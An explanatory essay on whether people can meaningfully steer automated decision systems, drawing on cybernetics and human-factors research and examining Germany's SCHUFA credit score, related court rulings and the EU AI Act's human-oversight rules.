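# Whether human judgement can keep steering automated systems in credit, information and security

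## What it means for people to steer an automated system

An automated decision system takes in data about a person or a situation and produces a score, a ranking, a recommendation or an action. Banks use such systems to rank loan applicants, social media companies use them to order what people read, and armed forces use them to help pick out targets. Each is part of a socio-technical system, meaning the people, rules, organisations and machines that jointly produce a decision. A bank's scoring software, for example, works alongside loan officers, managers, lending rules and data suppliers. Steering such a system means setting its goals, seeing where it is heading, and being able to change its course in time. A person can have one of these powers without the others, as when a clerk sees the software refuse sound applicants every week but has no means of changing it.

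### One loan application

In an invented case, a self-employed woman applies online for a loan of 8,000 euros. Software estimates the probability that she will fail to repay, compares it with a threshold and refuses her within a second. People had shaped that decision well before she applied. Managers had chosen the aim of keeping losses from bad loans low. They might instead have chosen to increase profit per customer or the number of sound borrowers served. Data scientists had turned the aim into an optimisation objective, the quantity that builders set a system to maximise or minimise. Someone in the risk department had set the threshold at, say, a 6% chance of default. A higher threshold would let in more people who repay and more who do not.

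People can also act afterwards. A loan officer may review the file before the refusal goes out and may override it, meaning make a decision that differs from the system's recommendation. If the applicant complains, a complaints team, an ombudsman or a judge may hear the appeal. The officer and the judge usually deal with one case, while whoever moves the threshold changes the result for thousands of people without considering them individually.

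It can be hard to say which of these acts is "the decision". *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* (2023) draws on five months that one researcher spent with a team installing software for an English local authority. The software predicted which older residents were likely to fall. Team members kept reminding one another that it did not decide anyone's care, because a call-centre worker did that by telephone. But the predictions determined whom the call centre rang, so a resident wrongly rated as low-risk got no call in which a worker could correct the error.

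The loan applicant knows almost nothing of this. A system is opaque when the people it affects, or the people in charge of it, cannot tell what its goal is or why it gave a result. Opacity to those in charge matters as much as opacity to those affected, since a bank that buys its score from another company may know nearly as little as its customers.

### Correcting errors and judging aims

Suppose the loan officer finds that the software counted one of the applicant's debts twice. That is an error by the bank's own standard, and correcting it serves the bank's aim. Now suppose every figure is right, and the software refused her because self-employed people as a group default slightly more often. The software has not malfunctioned, but rechecking the figures can't settle whether the bank ought to judge her by that average, because that is a question about what the bank's aim should be.

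*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects a single output, as when a radiologist fixes a faulty machine-written report. In systemic oversight, developers review many results together and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Systemic oversight can change much more than correcting single cases does, but a bank could retrain its model every month for years without asking what the lending is for.

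Steering an automated system takes wisdom, meaning judgement about which aims are worth having, which exceptions matter and when to stop, as distinct from skill at reaching a given aim. Aristotle drew this distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he separated practical wisdom (*phronesis*) from cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has picked, which is admirable if the target is good and knavery if it is bad. Practical wisdom deals with particular situations as well as general rules, so it needs experience, and Aristotle thought this was why young people can excel at geometry and still lack it. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed a "balance theory", in which a wise person uses what they know for a common good and weighs their own interests against those of other people and the wider community, over both the short and the long term. A model that predicts default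 very well has something like Aristotle's cleverness, but the bank still has to supply the practical wisdom.

People steering an automated system may not exercise good judgement. A loan officer, for example, can be prejudiced or tired. In *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis concluded from 122 interviews with senior professionals in Italian organisations that AI helps most with data and information, while human discretion is crucial where context and ethics matter. But managers have an obvious stake in that conclusion, and their accounts of their own judgement may not reflect how good it is.

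### The purpose put into the machine

A bank cannot measure whether someone is "a good borrower", so it measures something related, such as whether past customers missed payments within a year. A measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about is called a proxy. Clicks, for example, are a proxy for an article's value to its reader. Two old warnings concern what happens when a machine optimises hard for a proxy.

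Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive.

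Wiener disputed a view of his day that a machine does only what its makers put into it and so can always be corrected. His counter-example was a draughts program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the man who had programmed it. Its makers no longer understood many of the steps behind its moves. They could work them out eventually, but criticism is of little use once the machine has finished. An operator who can stop a machine also needs to know when to stop it. Wiener compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are.

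The other warning came from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The owner of the bottle factory had the wrong target from the first day, whereas Goodhart's law concerns measures that were good until somebody used them as targets. Suppose people with few credit cards repay more reliably. Once applicants learn that the bank rewards this, they close accounts before they apply, and the number of cards becomes a weaker predictor of repayment. People therefore need to revisit even a well-chosen objective.

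### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe human control by a person's position relative to the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, like an officer who signs every refusal. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene, like a manager who follows the day's approvals on a screen and can suspend them. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the system runs. They can only set it up beforehand and repair any damage later.

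These labels describe a person's position in the process but not whether the person can do anything useful there. Someone who signs 400 refusals in a morning is in the loop but is approving them without real review. European data protection authorities recognised this problem in 2017, when they asked for a reviewer with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied process plants and flight decks, gave the classic account of why competence is hard to maintain. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hard part. One remaining job is monitoring, but experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An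 alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper problem is that the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training, partly because skills fade without use. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain her "irony" as a solution that increases the problem.

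Not all of this applies to a bank, because a loan officer has more time to decide than a reactor operator. But a loan officer who sees hundreds of sound recommendations in a row has the same reason to stop checking them. The officer is also susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss what the machine did not flag. Experimenters have since tested for it in decisions of this kind.

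W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, had put a more abstract limit on the overseer in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He described a game on a table. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet is the outcome. Assume that no outcome appears twice in any column, so that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different results. With nine rows and three columns, the regulator cannot hold the outcomes to fewer than 9/3 = 3 kinds, however well it plays. Ashby's law of requisite variety generalises this. If V stands for variety, the number of distinct possibilities on a logarithmic scale, then

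V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

He also concluded from this that a regulator can do no more than its channel of information allows. For example, an officer who sees one number and has two buttons cannot give a different, fitting answer to each of forty kinds of unusual applicant.

A controller does not always need as much variety as the thing it controls, because the surroundings absorb some disturbances by themselves. Heylighen and Joslyn make this point in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* to correct a common short version of the law. They subtract a constant K for this buffering from the right-hand side of the law's formula. A bacterium, for example, copes with a complicated environment using only two responses, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Similarly, a bank that caps automatic loans at 500 euros limits the harm from any single wrong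 approval without anyone having to recognise what went wrong.

### What ten reviewers can catch

In an invented example, a lender makes 10,000 automated decisions a day, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Ten reviewers read 50 files each and catch half of the errors they see. If the lender picks those 500 files at random, about ten contain an error and the reviewers catch five, leaving 195 errors in place. If it picks files in which errors are three times as common, perhaps those close to the threshold, about 30 contain an error and the reviewers catch 15. The lender would need 200 reviewers to read every file, and at the same catch rate they would still miss 100 errors.

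Reviewers also make mistakes. In the random pile, 490 files are correct. If the reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of them, they add about five errors, which offsets the corrections they made that day.

Suppose the software treats a gap between two contracts as unemployment, and this rule causes 60 of the 200 daily errors. Changing the rule would prevent all 60 each day without anyone opening a file. The random sample could reveal the problem. In ten working days, reviewers would catch about 50 errors, about 15 of them caused by the faulty rule, which is enough for an attentive person to see a pattern. The five daily catches are therefore more useful as evidence than as repairs, provided the reviewers record causes and someone who can change the rule reads their notes.

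Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that a firm with enough staff to review every decision faithfully would not need the automation. This argument is hard to rebut as a case against full review, but it has less force against reviewing well-chosen samples. Clyde rightly notes, however, that on social networks the machine picks which posts content moderators see. Similarly, a lender that reads only flagged files will never learn about the errors its flag misses, which is a good reason to keep part of the sample random.

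### Control and blame

"Meaningful human control" began as a slogan in the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments endorsed it but few could define it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For example, an image classifier separated wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it relied on the snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A run of correct answers is therefore poor evidence of tracking. A better test is how the system would respond if the relevant facts were different, such as whether a loan applicant's score would change if she had ten years of steady income.

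The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Imagine that the bank's modellers know the score works badly for recent immigrants but assume that loan officers will make allowances, while the officers accept responsibility for refusals but believe the score works for everyone. No one in either group meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

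Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly, since the relevant reasons may be those of a designer or a legislature. Meeting both conditions also doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it, and a lender that sets out to trap poor customers in debt would have control in the same sense. Their account also leaves open whose reasons count. Shareholders, applicants and regulators want different things from a credit score, so people who agree on the definition can still disagree about whether a given bank meets it.

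Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that buckles to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technological system. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the core, but the control room had no direct indicator of the critical cooling water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. A loan officer who signs a refusal without the time or information to question it is in a similar position.

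### Five questions

These arguments lead to five questions that one can put to a credit score, a news feed or a targeting system alike.

1. **Who chose the aim, and who can change it?** In the loan case managers chose it, and the officer who meets the applicant cannot touch it.
2. **Can anyone see a bad result?** A bank sees the customers who default. It does not see the people it refused who would have repaid, so one whole kind of error leaves no trace in its books.
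3. **Is there time?** A refused applicant can wait a week for a second look, though perhaps not the year that a court takes. Wiener's bottle manufacturer needed his warning six months earlier.
4. **Does the person who sees the problem have the power to act?** That power may be an override in one case or a change to the rule behind many, and a reviewer often has only the override.
5. **Does the check hold when the operator would rather it did not?** The operator here is the organisation that runs the system.

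The last question is the reason for institutional oversight, meaning checks by bodies other than the operator's on-duty staff, such as courts, regulators, auditors, researchers and legislatures. The ten reviewers in the example work for the lender. If the faulty rule saves the lender money, their notes may go unread, and a manager can cut the team to five. A regulator does not depend on the lender for its budget, but it sees less of the lender's operations and sees it later, while the software keeps making 200 mistakes a day.

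## Germany's SCHUFA credit score: who decides on a loan

SCHUFA is a private company in Wiesbaden that sells information about whether people pay their bills. By its own count, it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany. Its roughly 10,000 business partners include banks, credit card companies and online shops, according to *Neuer Schufa-Score*, a news article on the company's recent reform. These partners supply the data and buy the results. SCHUFA's main product is the score, a single number that expresses how likely someone is to pay. To calculate it, SCHUFA places a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as the others did.

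SCHUFA lends no money and has no contract with the applicant, so it has long maintained that the bank decides whether to lend. But the bank can tell a rejected applicant that the score was too low.

### From data entry to the traffic light

In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how German lenders decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 experts in 13 sessions. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders, and the other nine came from debt counselling, research, law, SCHUFA and BaFin, the German financial regulator.

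The applicant enters her income, expenses and other details online or at a branch, where a front-desk adviser can help. The bank's software combines these with what the bank already knows, such as the history of her account, and produces an internal rating. The bank also obtains an outside score, usually from SCHUFA. A set of rules then turns all this into a recommendation. According to the interviewees, these rules are fixed and don't use machine learning. Managers set the rules, and IT staff write them into the software.

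The software shows the adviser its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the software has reached no clear result, so the adviser passes the file to a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the software. In special circumstances, staff can override a green or red light, or take the application out of the software and handle it by hand.

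The yellow light is a sensible way to use scarce analysts, and Züger and colleagues recommend it for other fields. But it misses cases where the software gives a wrong result with high confidence. The adviser then sees a red light, and the applicant depends on someone at the front desk noticing the mistake.

### Exceptions that people make

One adviser told the researchers about a man close to retirement who had accepted a severance payment from his employer. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the payment would easily support him until then. No existing rating system could account for this. The data listed him as having no income, so the recommendation would always be negative unless a person overruled it. In another case, a banker had not expected the bank to give a home loan to parents on parental leave, until an employee found their situation understandable and suggested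 doing everything manually.

These interventions served the bank's own aim, since a couple with ten months of money and a pension on the way is a good risk by the bank's standard. Züger and colleagues propose a separate name for this work, the "special case handling role", because the employee recognises that the case lies outside what the software can represent, rather than repairing a malfunction or correcting a bias.

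An internal banking expert complained that online forms have no free text field, so customers cannot describe a situation that doesn't fit the boxes. An adviser in a branch can ask about it, but someone who applies through an app has to know for herself which details matter and where to enter them. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave the applicant as the only person who handles her case.

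Human discretion can also lead a bank to refuse a sound applicant. An adviser described a business customer whose application looked fine to him, but the credit department turned it down because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. A financial researcher had heard a lender's representative say at a conference that an employee's bad gut feeling is enough for the bank to refuse even a consumer loan that otherwise looks good. Even if the applicant is told this reason, she can no more check it than she could check a secret formula.

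How staff use their discretion depends partly on how they are paid. Bonuses based on loan volume give them a reason to approve, while bonuses based on accurate forecasts give them a reason to be careful. Employees who fear serious consequences for a single bad loan may also be reluctant to override a red light. Some staff misunderstood the software, calling it AI even though they used it constantly, while managers explained that it followed rules. An adviser who believes the software learned from millions of past loans has a reason to defer to it. She would lose that reason if she knew that her own managers had written the rules.

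The interviewees insisted that people, not machines, make lending decisions. They may be right, but most of them work in the industry, and the interviews provide no data on how often staff overrule a red light or how the resulting loans turned out. Züger and colleagues say that a comparison with full automation was beyond their study. Finding out whether the human reviewer improves the result would require an experiment, such as the one other researchers have run with bankers.

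### The lender's break-even point

For a bank, a good credit decision is at least profitable and legal, and keeps defaults low. The arithmetic of the profitable part is simple. Suppose a loan earns the bank €600 if the customer repays it and costs the bank €6,000 if she defaults. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit is

600 × (1 − p) − 6,000 × p = 600 − 6,600p.

This is positive as long as p is below 600/6,600, or about 9.1%. At a 6% chance of default, the bank expects to earn €204 per loan, while at 12% it expects to lose €192.

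Suppose 100 applicants each have a 12% chance of default. On average, 88 would repay. Lending to all 100 would earn €52,800 from those 88 and lose €72,000 on the other 12, so the bank does better if it refuses everyone. That decision is correct by the bank's standard, even though 88 people who would have repaid go without a loan. An analyst who could tell the two groups apart would help both the bank and the 88, which is the commercial case for human review. But the bank can't pay for much of her time on a loan that earns €600.

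The 9.1% break-even point depends on what the bank earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default, not on the applicants. If the bank charged more and earned €900 on each repaid loan, the break-even point would rise to 900/6,900, or 13.0%, and the same 100 people would qualify, as long as the higher price did not cause more of them to default.

The calculation also leaves out the loan's effect on the borrower, which can justify lending either more or less. Suppose the loan is worth €1,500 to her after interest, because it buys a van for her business, and a default would cost her €4,000 in fees and later trouble. Counting both the bank and the borrower, the loan does more good than harm if p is below 2,100/12,100, or 17.4%. If a default would instead cost her €20,000 because her business would fail too, the limit falls to 2,100/28,100, or 7.5%. Loans with an 8% chance of default would then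 do more harm than good overall, but the bank would still earn money on them.

The calculation also does not take into account who is refused. If young people or the self-employed have short or irregular records, their estimated risk, p, may be higher, and refusals will then be concentrated among them. An analyst who notices this can argue that a particular applicant's p is really 4%, but cannot change how the bank treats an applicant whose p is 12%.

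### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to express their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Under Article 15, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

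A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it delete any she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the lending decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner sided with SCHUFA in 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether the score was itself a decision.

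The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-634/21, holds that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, automated processing alone produces it, and it significantly affects the person. The judges held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. Whether the score significantly affects the applicant depended on how lenders use it, and here the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a score that is too low leads the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If the score determines the bank's refusal, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

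The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not require SCHUFA to explain the logic of the score, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank would have a duty to explain it, but banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

Nathan Genicot points out in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that, under the judgment, the same score counts as a decision if one bank rejects everyone below a threshold, but not if another bank treats it as one factor among several. Yet SCHUFA has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how the buyer will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit bureau's score as a decision. He compares this with the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires bureaus to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, however the score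 is later used, though they may charge a fee.

It also makes the law depend on facts about daily practice that outsiders rarely have. The Wiesbaden court found that low scores almost always end in refusal, while bankers told Züger and colleagues that people decide. Both could be true if analysts have real freedom over yellow lights but a very low score produces a red light that staff seldom question. A regulator could settle the matter for any given bank by asking for its records of overrides.

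OQ's case went back to the court in Wiesbaden. On 19 November 2025, seven years after her complaint, the court found that SCHUFA had not adequately explained the factors and weights behind her score of 85.96%. It required the data protection authority to enforce a proper explanation, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

### Explanations and trade secrets

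For most of that time, German law had allowed SCHUFA to keep its scoring method secret. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that SCHUFA did not have to disclose its formula, weights or comparison groups. Blasek (2025), in *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, writes that applicants could get plenty of general information, and perhaps the name of the statistical method, but not which of their own data had counted or how much. Without those details, their right to contest the decision was of little use.

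In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must reveal, in a case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). As Blasek summarises it, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It can do this, for example, by showing how far a change in her data would have changed the result. It does not have to hand over its algorithm or explain it in full detail. Trade secrets remain a legitimate concern but cannot justify refusing all information. If a company claims that something is secret, the data protection authority or a court must weigh its interest against hers.

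Telling a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision can help her correct errors in her own case, but it gives her little help in judging the criteria. A bureau might tell her, for instance, that she would have passed the bank's threshold if her oldest bank account had been five years old instead of one. She could then check whether the bureau had the right date, but not whether the age of an account is a good reason to refuse anyone, since that depends on the records of millions of other people.

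### Enforcement in 2025

Two authorities acted on these rulings in September 2025, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The Austrian case began when the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute, using a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection. It prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores from this customer's data for automated decisions unless the customer consents. No exception applied, because the bureau had no contract with the customer, no legal authorisation and no consent.

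The authority was more lenient with the supplier, accepting its automated check as necessary for entering into a contract and reprimanding it only for not giving the customer enough information. A company that rejects customers without any human review may therefore have a valid exception that its score provider lacks. The order against KSV1870 concerns one complainant's data. Other customers can cite it, but it does not by itself change how the bureau treats them.

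Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to customers who asked why it had automatically rejected their credit card applications. The fine was not for automating the decisions, so a lender could meet the authority's objection by explaining its rejections better, without approving any more applications.

### Twelve criteria instead of 250

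SCHUFA's older system used more than 250 criteria to produce six scores for different industries, and Blasek quotes an admission that over 100 of them were partly hard to explain. On 17 March 2026 the company introduced a new score with twelve published criteria. Each criterion contributes points, so consumers can add up their own score. Payment disruptions, such as defaults and collection proceedings, count most heavily against a person, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. Other criteria include recent credit enquiries and the age of a person's oldest credit card. Anyone can see their data and score in a free online account.

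Some consumers remain dissatisfied with the score even though they know its criteria. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, published in June 2026 by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), evaluates complaints that advice centres received between March and May. People reported that their rating had dropped when the new score was introduced, although their finances had not changed. A man with more than €300,000 in accessible funds and no debts received 695 points. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated his short records as a risk, although they are normal at his age. Another consumer wanted to correct the recorded age of his address, but SCHUFA offered to do so only if he paid for an official certificate.

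The federation says its cases don't show how common such problems are. People whose score went up had no reason to visit an advice centre. A lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since the old and new scales are not comparable and a rich person can still pay bills late. The complaint about the certificate is different because it concerns a person who faces a fee when he tries to correct what he believes is an error.

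Some complaints concern the effect of publishing the criteria. Several consumers lost points for changing their bank or electricity supplier to save money, and some said they now felt obliged to consider the score before switching. This is an example of Goodhart's law on a national scale, and it may also weaken competition among banks and suppliers, as Blasek warned before the launch. Keeping the criteria secret would reduce this problem, but people would then be unable to correct errors or object to a criterion.

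Blasek also notes that SCHUFA can publish the number of points for each answer and still give no better reason for them than that its statistics support them. She asks whether this simply leads "from one black box into the next". She welcomes the removal of age and address from the criteria, although Mondaq's account still lists age among them. Even if age is not a criterion, the length of someone's credit history depends heavily on how old they are, which was the 22-year-old's complaint.

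Neither Blasek nor the consumer federation gives figures on how well the new score predicts default, and complaints cannot provide them. Testing this would require grouping a large number of borrowers by score and comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Small errors matter near the break-even point. In the example above, a bank that lends at an estimated default rate of 9% expects to earn €6 per loan, but if the true rate is 12%, it loses €192 per loan. A score that is accurate on average can also work badly for a particular group, such as recent immigrants. The test also leaves out people whose scores were too far below the threshold for any lender to give them credit.

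Such tests need old data. In July 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA kept a separate archive of millions of outdated records, which did not appear when people asked for their data. The lawyer Beata Hubrig recounts the affair in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026). SCHUFA defended the archive as necessary for developing its scores scientifically. In October, after legal warnings and public pressure, it said that it would include the archive in its answers. SCHUFA's defence has some merit, because nobody can check a forecast without a record of what happened afterwards, but people could not object to a use of their data that they did not know about.

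SCHUFA will keep supplying its old scores for particular industries and clients alongside the new one until the end of 2028 at the latest, according to UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules*, which cites Der Spiegel. A consumer may therefore see the new score in her account while a lender uses an old one. From 20 November 2026, the free copy of a person's data is to include the old scores too. For scores that companies request from that day on, it is also to give the most important criteria and an indicator of forecast quality.

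### The 2026 ruling and section 37a

In 2023, four people asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their scores, and a higher court in Dresden later ordered the company to disclose more, including the weights of its criteria. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set those orders aside because the Dresden judges had not established that a score had led to a decision against any of the four. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), a claimant can now establish this by showing that SCHUFA sent her score to a company and that the company decided against her at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA can try to rebut this.

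That removes a serious obstacle, since a rejected customer cannot see a bank's internal files. Hubrig welcomes it but objects that people can learn how the system weighs their data only after they have been rejected. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage next year can ask for the data that SCHUFA stores about her, but on this reading of the GDPR, she cannot demand to know how much each item matters until a lender has turned her down.

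A new provision of German law, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, will replace section 31 on 20 November 2026. The Wiesbaden court had doubted that section 31 was compatible with EU law. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* lists the data that may no longer be used in a score: age, gender, name, address data, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and especially sensitive data such as health records. Any other data must be shown to be relevant using a recognised statistical method. It is still unsettled whether "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address.

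Reports differ on how much section 37a will help people who have not yet been refused a loan or tenancy. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), the law requires SCHUFA to explain its methods clearly whether or not there has been a refusal. Hubrig expects little improvement because she thinks the section keeps the GDPR's condition that the score must have been decisive. SCHUFA plans to add explanations to the free data copy, which suggests that Reuters' reading will prevail in routine cases, but Reuters thinks further litigation may follow.

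Bitkom (2026), the association of the German digital industry, argued in February that banning the use of address and account data without exceptions would endanger established fraud prevention methods and harm consumers. Fraud checks and credit scores serve different purposes, so a narrower rule might have met this objection. Still, the ban is the clearest case here of someone outside the industry changing what a score may take into account. Judges had mostly dealt with who must explain a score, and to whom. Parliament removed whole categories of data for every applicant, which no loan officer could do by overriding a red light.

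Section 37a does not decide what lenders should aim at. A bank can comply with it and still refuse everyone above a 9.1% risk of default. In May 2026 members of the opposition party Die Linke asked the government whether it had examined alternatives under stronger public control or state ownership. *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Willnat, Achelwilm et al., 2026) also asks whether private bureaus are a suitable way to assess people's ability to pay. A public bureau could publish its error rates and answer to parliament, but lenders would still choose their own thresholds unless the law limited them.

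In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed, and to state that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help companies that automate decisions about their own contracts, like the Austrian energy supplier, more than a credit bureau that has no contract with the applicant. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the change, and the existing Article 22 applies until they do.

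## The European rule that people must oversee high-risk AI, and an experiment on its premise

Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision at issue in the SCHUFA case, applies when automated processing alone produces a decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also covers systems that only advise a person. It imposes extra duties, including human oversight, on uses it classes as "high-risk". The list of these uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit score, but not detecting financial fraud.

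Not every lending program counts as AI under the Act. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so the Act may not cover the traffic light in a German bank, but it does cover a score that a computer learned from past loans.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a lending model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under Article 14 (July 2026 wording, from the European Commission's *Article 14* page), the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both.

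The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must be able to disregard or reverse any result, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it with a button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A person does not have to approve each decision, so an overseer may either do so ("in the loop") or monitor the system and intervene when needed ("on the loop"). The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt.

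The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. A bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A bank that follows the existing financial rules on internal governance is treated as fulfilling the monitoring duty.

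These articles set no minimum time per file or share of errors that overseers must catch. The officer who signs 400 refusals in a morning could have a training certificate and full formal authority. The articles also do not give overseers the power to change the system's objective or threshold.

Banks were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The amendments moved the start date for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers all the high-risk duties, which include those in Articles 14 and 26.

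### Hiring and lending with real applicants

The premise of Article 14 is that a person who understands a system and can overrule it will prevent some of the harm it would otherwise do. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested this premise in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

The researchers wanted to use real applicants, because participants may not care whom they pick in a made-up case. So they first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers, such as 2 + 4 + 3 + 7. Each was also offered a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300, and decided how much, if any, of the 300 to return. On average, they solved 61 sums and returned 108 points.

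The researchers then trained models to predict who would perform well. The "fair" AI used a person's age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" AI used all of these plus gender and nationality. The team had first tried reweighting the training data, but could not get this to protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both. Removing them lowered the lending model's accuracy from about 92% to 85%. It also does not guarantee fair results, since income can still carry information about gender.

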